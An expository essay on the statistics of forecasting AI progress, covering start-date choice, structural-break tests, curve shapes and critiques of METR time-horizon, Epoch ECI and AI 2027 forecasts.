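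Longer tasks should help to estimate the strongest models' horizons, but they don't guarantee a consistent scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise with human time at a different rate for tasks longer than a day than for shorter ones. If older models have results only on the old tasks and newer models only on the new ones, a change of suite can look like a change in growth. METR guarded against this in January by re-estimating 14 models on its enlarged suite. A forecaster who joins the old and new series similarly needs models tested on both suites, and can then check whether the trend has the same slope within each suite.

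## Choosing the start date

A forecaster who starts the trend line early can fit it to many models, but has to assume that one rate of progress held throughout. A forecaster who starts it late can estimate the current rate, but from only a handful of models. Economists face the same choice. *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, by Inoue, Jin and Rossi, gives the example of forecasting inflation in 2014 from either the last 30 years of data or the last ten.

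Statisticians call the span of data used to fit a trend the *window*. If developers release frontier models at a steady pace and the models scatter independently around a straight trend, cutting the window from eight years to two makes the margin of error on the slope eight times as wide. The shorter window contains a quarter as many models, which doubles the margin, and they span a quarter of the time, which multiplies it by another four.

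A long window goes wrong when the rate has changed. If the new rate applies only to the last fraction $m$ of the window, a straight line through evenly spread models has the slope

$$b = b_{\text{old}} + (3m^2 - 2m^3)(b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

When $m$ is a quarter, the slope moves only 16% of the way from the old rate to the new one. For example, if horizons double every seven months for six years and then every 3.5 months for two years, the fitted line has a doubling time of about six months, and a forecast that extends it misses most of the speedup.

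### Time horizons by start date

METR's figure of about seven months comes from a line that starts in 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR's original estimate of the rate since 2024 was one doubling every three to five months and relied on only six models. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three start dates:

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
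|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite. The 196 days in the last column comes from a hybrid series that joins the old estimates for those three models to the new estimates for later models.

The start date has a large effect on the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons grow from there at the rates fitted to the enlarged suite, they reach one working month in early 2028 with a fit starting in 2019, in mid-2027 with a fit starting in 2023, and in January 2027 with a fit starting in 2024.

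Later start dates also make the estimate more sensitive to individual models. The enlarged suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. These models are at the two ends of a trend line that starts in 2023, so the changes made that line steeper. On a trend line from 2019, the GPT-4 versions are nearer the middle and have less influence on the slope.

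METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure. The interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for the choice of start year or for chance in which models came out when. The enlarged suite covers 11 frontier models, at most ten of them from 2024 or later.

### Whether something changed in 2024

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of a speed-up. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three related changes from the same few months: developers used more computing power to run models, they relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after initial training, and models began to write out their reasoning.

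Taking the start date from an outside event that is a known cause of the trend also reduces the risk of overfitting, because the analyst has not searched the series for a date. The choice of event can still depend on the data, though. If any of five events would have served equally well, a cautious analyst would require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05.

Even if the change was real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would make horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would, and growth would then continue from that higher level at the old rate. A forecast that extended the faster trend would be accurate for 2026 but increasingly too high afterwards.

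A commenter on the post thinks this had already happened with 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning scaled up, and return to their earlier slope after o3. But METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. Measurement error is another possible explanation, because it inflates the newest 50% horizons most.

### The claimed speed-up on the Epoch Capabilities Index

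A second series seems to show the same change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 models that had the highest ECI score to date when they were released. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors.

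The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an increase of 85%. Epoch then randomly resampled the data and repeated the search. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and their scores do not fit a straight line well. The record rose by 14.6 points in just over three months, from Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. It then rose by only 0.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The slope of 8.3 averages a steep rise with a near standstill. Epoch urges caution with scores from before 2023 and reports that leaving them out does not change its conclusions much. But without those scores, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only real frontier models before the break.

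The date is also a little early for the usual explanation, reasoning models. The interval ends in August 2024, and the first reasoning models appeared in September. This mismatch may come from requiring the two lines to meet. Joined lines cannot represent a sudden jump, so if reasoning models caused one, the best fit would start the steeper slope too soon.

Epoch's later analyses drop that requirement and fit separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Using data from September 2026, Epoch found slopes of 14 points a year for 13 record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year for 10 non-reasoning models. The lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The slower rate is 6 rather than 8 mainly because the data start in 2023, after the steep rise of early 2022. The start date therefore affects the slower rate as well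 as the faster one.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole change. In the same data, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11 points the following year. Either progress in non-reasoning models sped up too, or the early GPT-4 score is too high. The 90% interval for that score runs from 121 to 130, which is wide enough to allow the second explanation.

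### How far the series confirm each other

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared their predictions for later models. The first three series sped up relative to a straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well.

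WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's conditions are unusual, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three series that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

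The ECI and METR's series are only partly independent. METR uses its own tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in METR's long tasks produced the speed-up. But both series measure the same succession of AI models. Of the 13 ECI record-setters from GPT-4 onwards, six also appear in the METR data that Epoch used: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3 and GPT-5. If developers happened to release several unusually good models close together, both series would show a speed-up. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the two series amount to 1.2 trials under the formula for the effective number of trials.

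The two series also differ in the size and date of the speed-up. When Epoch AI applied its breakpoint method to METR's original series, it found that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. The change in the ECI was about twice as large and came six months earlier. The two series are stronger evidence for a speed-up sometime around 2024 than for any particular date or rate.

### Testing a break that nobody dated in advance

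An analyst who places the break where the slope seems to change has searched over dates. The ordinary test assumes one date fixed in advance, so it finds a break too often when used this way.

The *sup-F test* allows for this search. ("Sup" is short for supremum, which here means the largest value.) It has four steps:

1. Exclude dates near either end of the series, usually the first and last 15%, because a break there would leave too few points on one side.
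2. At each remaining date $\tau$, fit the trend with and without a break and compute
$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_\tau}{\text{RSS}_\tau/(n-k)}$$
where $\text{RSS}_0$ and $\text{RSS}_\tau$ are the sums of squared errors without and with the break, $n$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of coefficients in the fit with the break. This version is for a break that changes one coefficient.
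3. Keep the largest $F$.
4. Compare it with the largest values that series without a break would produce.

For one coefficient and a date fixed in advance, $F$ has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level in a large sample. $F$ is then the square of the $t$ statistic, so $|t|$ has to exceed 1.96. When the date is chosen by searching the middle 70% of the series, the threshold for $F$ rises to 8.68, according to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003). That figure comes from simulations, which slightly understate the maximum. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the threshold directly and got 8.86, but both figures correspond to a $|t|$ just under 3.

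An $F$ of 8.86 has a p-value of about 0.003 if the date was fixed in advance, but 0.05 if it was chosen by searching, about the same increase as from running 18 independent tests. An analyst who picked the date with the largest $F$ and still used the fixed-date threshold of 3.84 would find a break in roughly 40% of long series that had none. The threshold that accounts for the search rises with the range of dates searched, from 8.04 for the middle half of the series to 9.32 for the middle 80%.

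### Breaks in a time trend

Those thresholds assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the series, but time keeps increasing. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended Andrews's approach to series with trends. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) gives a threshold of 13.70 for a break in both the level and slope of a straight trend when the search covers the middle 90% of the series, compared with 12.80 in Andrews's table.

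The type of noise also matters when choosing a start date. A model that beats the trend may be a one-off, or it may raise the starting point for every later model. In the second case the errors add up, and a few good releases in a row can look like a change in slope. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) presents a test for analysts who don't know which kind of noise is present, and reports nearly the same rate of false alarms for both kinds.

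Epoch did not publish a sup-F test for the ECI, but its results can be used to approximate one. Epoch compared a one-line fit with a two-line fit using AIC and BIC, scores that measure fit and penalise extra coefficients. Removing the penalties gives a test statistic of about 9.1, which is comparable to $F$ in a large sample. This is far above 3.84, the threshold for a break date fixed in advance, and just below 9.32, the threshold for a search over the middle 80% of dates.

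The right threshold is probably lower than 9.32 because Epoch's two lines have to meet. With that constraint, moving the break by a few weeks barely changes the fit, so the search amounts to fewer independent attempts. For evenly spaced models with independent errors, the threshold is between 6.5 and 7. The ECI break passes this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.015, compared with 0.003 if the date were fixed in advance.

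The ECI data do not meet those conditions very well. Four of the six models before the break came out within just over three months. The errors are probably not independent either, since Epoch kept only record-setting models, so each score has to be above the last. Epoch also found that two lines fit better than one, as measured by AIC, in 90% of its redrawn datasets. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but any bend in the real data carries over to the redrawn data. An auditor would also need to simulate series without a break and count how often the same search finds a break in them.

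The claim in METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress doubled again after October 2025 adds a second break to the one in 2024, and each additional break needs its own test. Kejriwal and Perron's *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* extends Perron and Yabu's method to test whether a series has one more break than an analyst has already accepted.

### Searching over windows

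Analysts can also try several start dates and report the trend line they like best, without mentioning a breakpoint. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied this problem in exchange-rate forecasting, where published papers had used windows from 42 to 216 observations. They simulated series of 200 observations in which neither of two models had a real advantage. A researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the best result would have declared a winner 17–25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Trying only five windows still produced a false winner more than 13% of the time.

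Rossi and Inoue run the comparison for every window between 15% and 85% of the sample. One version of their test takes the largest result and requires it to exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96. Another takes the average, which suits an analyst with no reason to prefer one window. Allowing for the search can strengthen a finding. When Rossi and Inoue applied their tests to exchange rates, they found stronger evidence that economic models could forecast them, because the models did best with short windows that earlier researchers had not tried.

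These tests need far more data than AI forecasters have. Fifteen per cent of 17 models is two or three, too few to fit a useful line, and little data would remain for checking the forecasts. AI forecasters can still adopt the practice of showing the result for every reasonable start date. A forecaster with no strong reason to prefer one date can also average the forecasts, an approach that Rossi and Inoue credit to Pesaran and Timmermann. For METR's three start dates, the average falls in mid-2027.

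### How many models it takes

To calculate what a short series can detect, suppose the old doubling time is known to be seven months and models scatter independently around the trend by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4). Also suppose that developers release one frontier model every three months and the analyst fits a line to the newest ones.

If the rate has doubled, five models spanning a year give an expected $t$ of about 2.7. That would be convincing if the date had been fixed in advance, but searching over dates raises the threshold to about 3. Nine models spanning two years give about 6.6, well above that threshold. A 40% speed-up, like the one Epoch found in METR's original series, gives only about 2.7 after two years.

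The start of 2024 is almost three years ago, so a lasting doubling of the rate should be visible despite the search over start dates. A smaller change, or a doubling within the past year, could easily go undetected. Dating the change is harder than detecting it. Epoch's interval for the date was 17 months wide, even with 11 record-setting models after its breakpoint.

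## Choosing the shape of the curve

After choosing which models to include and the start date, a forecaster still has to choose which curve to fit. Several shapes usually fit the past data about equally well, but the choice between them can move the predicted date of a distant milestone by years.

### The main candidates

Let $y$ be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so that each doubling adds 1 to $y$, and let $t$ be the time since the start of the series.

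| Shape | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | Exponential growth: every doubling takes the same time, $1/b$ |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Doublings get steadily faster if $c$ is positive |
| Power law | $y = a + bt^k$ | Doublings get faster if $k$ is above 1 and slower if it is below 1 |
| Saturating | $y = a + \dfrac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$ | An S-curve that levels off at $a + L$ |
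| Finite-time singularity | $y = a - b\log_2(T - t)$ | The horizon becomes infinite at date $T$ |

A line with a sudden change of slope is another option.

Exponential and superexponential curves stay close together for a while and then separate quickly. Suppose a model has a 12-hour time horizon and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches one working month after 15 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there after 13 months. Reaching a horizon of 125 working years takes 57 months on the first curve and 31 months on the second, which reaches infinity after 40 months.

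An S-curve in the horizon itself is also hard to recognise early. Its *inflection point* is where growth, in minutes per month, is fastest. Well before that point, the curve is almost exactly exponential. Even at the inflection point, it is only a factor of two below the exponential it started on, and a single measured horizon can easily be wrong by that much.

### Scores with a ceiling

Percentage scores need a bounded curve because they cannot pass 100%. A straight line through scores of 60% and 80%, a year apart, predicts 120% two years after the second score. An analyst can fit an S-curve to the scores, or convert each score $p$ to its *logit*, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fit a straight line to the logits. Moving from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95% raises the logit by about 1, so steady progress in logits gives smaller and smaller gains in percentage points. A benchmark curve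 that flattens near the top is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

The same reasoning applies to any share of a total. Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses a logistic curve for the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate, because it is the simplest way to keep a forecast between 0 and 1. Time horizons have no such limit, so anyone who fits a curve with a ceiling to them is making a claim about AI.

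### Four shapes fitted to the same data

A 2026 forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried four of these shapes on METR's enlarged task suite. It used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - d_i)}}$$

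Model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$, task $i$ has difficulty $d_i$, and $a_i$ is how sharply that task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, and it includes a random term because two tasks of the same length may not be equally hard. Ability follows one of the four shapes over time. The analysis is Bayesian, meaning it starts from *prior* distributions for the unknown quantities and updates them with the data.

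The four shapes had nearly identical accuracy, with predictive scores at most about 6 points apart. Their forecasts of the 50% horizon were much further apart:

| Shape | One-month horizon, mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
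| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for the first target and 31 months apart for the second. The author also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity barely moved from its prior, so a forecast using that date would mostly repeat the starting assumption.

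These dates look late compared with the earlier calculation, in which a four-month doubling time leads to a working month in spring 2027. One reason is that the data ended before Claude Opus 4.6. The two forecasts also seem to define a month differently. The linear fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so if the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours in September 2028, it would have been about 50 minutes at the end of 2025. If it reaches a calendar month of 730 hours instead, it would have been 3.6 hours, which is much closer to what METR measured.

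Kwa suggested in the comments that most of the shapes would fit badly if the series went back to GPT-2. When the author added the older models, the scores were within about 3 points of each other. All the smooth curves fit poorly at a kink around mid-2024. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The author distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a typical two-hour task. If half of all two-hour tasks are easier, with a 95% success rate, and half are harder, with a 45% rate, the model averages 70% across all two-hour tasks. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the author calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes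 on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR had reported 15 minutes.

Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the random-task version, because METR fits its logistic curve to all tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that random tasks are the right standard. But his Bayesian model, which used that standard, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time.

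The author then withdrew the statement that METR's figures describe typical tasks and accepted that the estimated times could explain the gap. The tenfold claim is therefore weak. Even if it were correct, it would matter less than the choice of curve, because it shifts the level of the trend. The author estimates that it would change forecasts by at most about a year, but in the post's table the linear forecast for a one-month 80% horizon moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

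### What the predictive scores measure

The post's scores come from *leave-one-out* cross-validation. The analyst removes one result at a time and records the probability that a fit to the rest gave to it. Adding up the logarithms gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the results except $y_i$. A curve that follows noise does badly on this test, because the noise in the missing result is different. But when the missing result is one model's attempt at one task, the same model's other attempts are still in the data. They help to pin down its ability whatever the shape of the trend, so the score contains little information about the shape.

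The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) reaches a similar goal without refitting:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is $2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$, where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower AIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises $\ln \hat{L}$ by more than 1. The related BIC adds $\ln n$ per parameter instead of 2, where $n$ is the number of data points. For short series, analysts often add $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ to the AIC. With 11 models, this correction makes the penalty for a three-coefficient curve about 5 points higher than for a straight line, instead of 2.

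The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes extra parameters. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it also means that a straight line can score best simply because the series is short. AIC also only estimates how well a curve would predict new measurements from the period it was fitted to. If the data end in 2026, two curves that agree until then will get similar scores even if one reaches infinity in 2029 and the other levels off.

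### The case for levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by a team mostly from the Wharton School, argues that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, but when the Wharton team fitted one to 15 frontier models, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

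Its S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased toward the S-curve, because the team fitted that curve to the horizon itself rather than to its logarithm. The team acknowledges this and that all its tests are in-sample.

Later models give a fairer test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 137 minutes, so the ceiling was about four hours. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes before the paper came out, but the paper's data stopped at GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The Opus 4.5 measurement alone was too uncertain to reject the curve. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the preprint came out, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.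 Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, about four times the ceiling.

The paper has a second, more interesting model, which multiplies two S-curves together. One represents the underlying language model and the other represents reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

The reasoning term $r(t)$ applies only to reasoning models. Each new technology can keep overall growth looking exponential after the previous one has slowed, so progress levels off only when breakthroughs stop. In the fit, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for the underlying models and in June 2026 for reasoning.

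This version stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's original trend gives a horizon of roughly four or five hours for that month, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were well above both curves before the predicted plateau began. These two fits failed, but that doesn't rule out a plateau at a higher level. The saturating curve in the Bayesian reanalysis fits about as well as the others, and growth could depend on a succession of breakthroughs even if the dates in this paper are wrong.

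### Forecasters who predicted a bend too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the Wharton paper first in a "hall of fame" of wrongly predicted bends. Next come solar power forecasts that showed installations levelling off, year after year, while they kept growing. Third are United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that it need not end at the time someone is analysing it.

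These cases show that experts can make this mistake for years, but not how often predicted bends fail to appear, because Alexander chose them for having failed. A fair count would start from a list of forecasts drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and include bends that forecasters predicted correctly and exponentials that stopped without warning. The repeated solar and birth-rate forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each series probably repeats one mistaken assumption. Alexander does include a real plateau, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

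For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, which expects a process to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted $t$ years, the chance that it changes within the next $s$ years is

$$\frac{s}{t + s}$$

Lindy's law estimates how soon a trend will change from the time since its last change. Counting from 2019, the trend in AI progress is seven years old and has a 22% chance of changing within two more years. But there is fairly good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, and a trend that is two and a half years old has a 44% chance of changing within two years. Using Lindy's law therefore still requires choosing a start date, and the law doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down.

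### The case for speeding up

One argument for superexponential growth is that measuring time horizons at a fixed success rate hides progress on long tasks. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. But their success rate fell more slowly with task length, so they were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

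The post proposes using that crossover point as the horizon. If $h_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the 50% horizon and slope of an AI model's logistic curve, and $h_h$ and $\beta_h$ are those of the human testers, the curves cross at

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta_m \log h_m - \beta_h \log h_h}{\beta_m - \beta_h}$$

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It becomes infinite when the two slopes are equal, so a curve with a finite-time singularity is a natural choice.

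The post compared the two curves using *Akaike weights*, which convert AIC differences into shares that add up to 1. For the human-relative horizon, the singularity curve got a weight of 0.99 and the exponential got 0.01. For METR's own 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, 0.55 to 0.45. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that the results depend heavily on which AI models are included.

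Claude Opus 4.5's result then seemed to confirm the singularity. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The jump happened because the model's slope (0.40) was so close to the human slope (0.38) that the formula divided by a number near zero. METR had warned that its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. If the testers had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of an estimated 22%, the horizon would have been 36 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 39 for Codex Max. METR also later found that its old penalty made the AI curves too shallow, which is another reason to doubt the result. The argument that people also struggle with long tasks is sound, but this measure is too unstable to date the singularity.

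*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a second argument. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. Because steady doublings can never reach infinity, it concludes that growth must become superexponential at some point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any real system is finite and must have a finite horizon, however long.

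The shape of the curve depends largely on how errors build up. If each step of a task carries a small chance of a mistake the AI cannot undo, the success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon stays finite. Length matters much less if the AI can notice and repair its mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AIs can already do this on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and that their horizons on these tasks are well into superexponential growth.

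Even if the argument about the endpoint is right, the horizon could double at a steady rate for another decade before the curve starts to steepen. An AI could also outperform people without an infinite 50% horizon. The human testers' curve implies a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks, so an AI that succeeded on 10% of them would do better than the testers and still have a 50% horizon below a month.

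### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and a superexponential curve. The superexponential version started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula this implies:

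$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

$H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T_0$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ is the 10% reduction. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite at $t = T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or target. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

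titotal also found the reasons for the curve weak. The *AI 2027* team had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this would make recent growth look faster than it really was, and Eli Lifland, one of the team, agreed to drop the argument. The team also thought that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. In a follow-up comment, titotal noted that the curve goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

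A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the superexponential curve hardly affected the result and that a faster exponential would have attracted less criticism. In a comparison the team published later, its model with median settings predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and in September 2028 with the exponential. The team also fixed errors that titotal and another critic had found, which moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The team kept the superexponential curve and said it should have given that curve more weight.

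The curve's shape matters even more in the replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Kwa's METR note reports that changing it can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a pure exponential delays that date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the doubling time is four months.

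Kwa also warns that a model with 33 parameters is prone to overfitting. The greater risk is probably that the data hardly constrain it, since the group says many of the values are intuitive guesses. Kwa's own alternative has eight parameters, assumes no superexponential growth in time horizons, and puts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. It also relies on educated guesses, and Kwa thinks testing it on past data is probably not feasible because AI automated little research before 2025.

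The group has since tried to reduce its dependence on this parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". In August they added forecasts based on revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 for full coding automation. He also estimated that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which puts full automation in May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, a rate the group derived from surveys of Anthropic staff, the date would be November 2027. An uplift of 20 is a clearer target than a time horizon, but the forecast still assumes exponential growth.

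The group moved its dates again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 an AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

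They responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This method relies on rare runs of a model that had just missed badly, and they discuss several ways it may be wrong. Simpler extrapolations, some linear and some exponential, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between the linear and exponential results is only partly reassuring, because the curves have little time to diverge before a target this close.

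The speed-up is a less certain input. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of score growth, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone sped up growth by a factor of about 1.7 under the main estimate, but only 1.08 under the lowest.

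## Testing the best fit against a simple rival

An analyst who tries many curves can always find one that fits best, but a much simpler method may forecast just as well. The useful test therefore compares the chosen curve's forecasts with those of a rival that involves no search.

For the logarithm of a capability measure, a natural rival is a *random walk with drift*. It starts from the latest value and adds the average past rate of growth:

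$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T - y_1}{T - 1}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_T$ are the first and latest values, and $h$ is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The random shocks add up, so if an AI model does better than expected, every later forecast starts from a higher point. In a trend-line forecast, the surprise is temporary and later models are back near the line.

From GPT-2 to o3, time horizons doubled 11.7 times in 2,253 days, or once every 193 days. At that rate, the random walk starts from o3's 110 minutes and reaches one working month in September 2028. METR's central forecast from the same data was mid-2029.

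The random walk has its own weakness, because it uses only the first and last models. If METR measured o3's horizon at twice its true value, the whole forecast is at least one doubling too high, whereas a trend line averages such errors over all the models. The random walk does better than the line when departures from the line are lasting advances, but worse when they are mostly measurement error. AI series probably contain both kinds of departure.

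The exact definition of the rival can decide the result. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) re-examined a dispute about whether economic models forecast inflation better than assuming no change. One team had used the last month's inflation rate as its no-change forecast, and the other the past year's. In the later part of the data, the monthly version was clearly inferior, but the yearly version had the smallest squared error of all the forecasts. Someone forecasting AI capabilities faces a similar choice about which period to use for the rival's drift. If horizon growth sped up in 2024, a rival that uses the average growth since 2019 is easier to beat than one that uses the average of the past two years. The forecaster should choose the rival before seeing the scores, or report the results for both.

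### Why a high R² proves little

Forecasters often defend a trend line with its $R^2$, the share of variation in the data that the line accounts for. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* notes that METR reported an $R^2$ of 0.98 for its exponential trend, which is a straight line on a log scale. A random walk can produce the same $R^2$, so the figure alone is not strong evidence for that trend.

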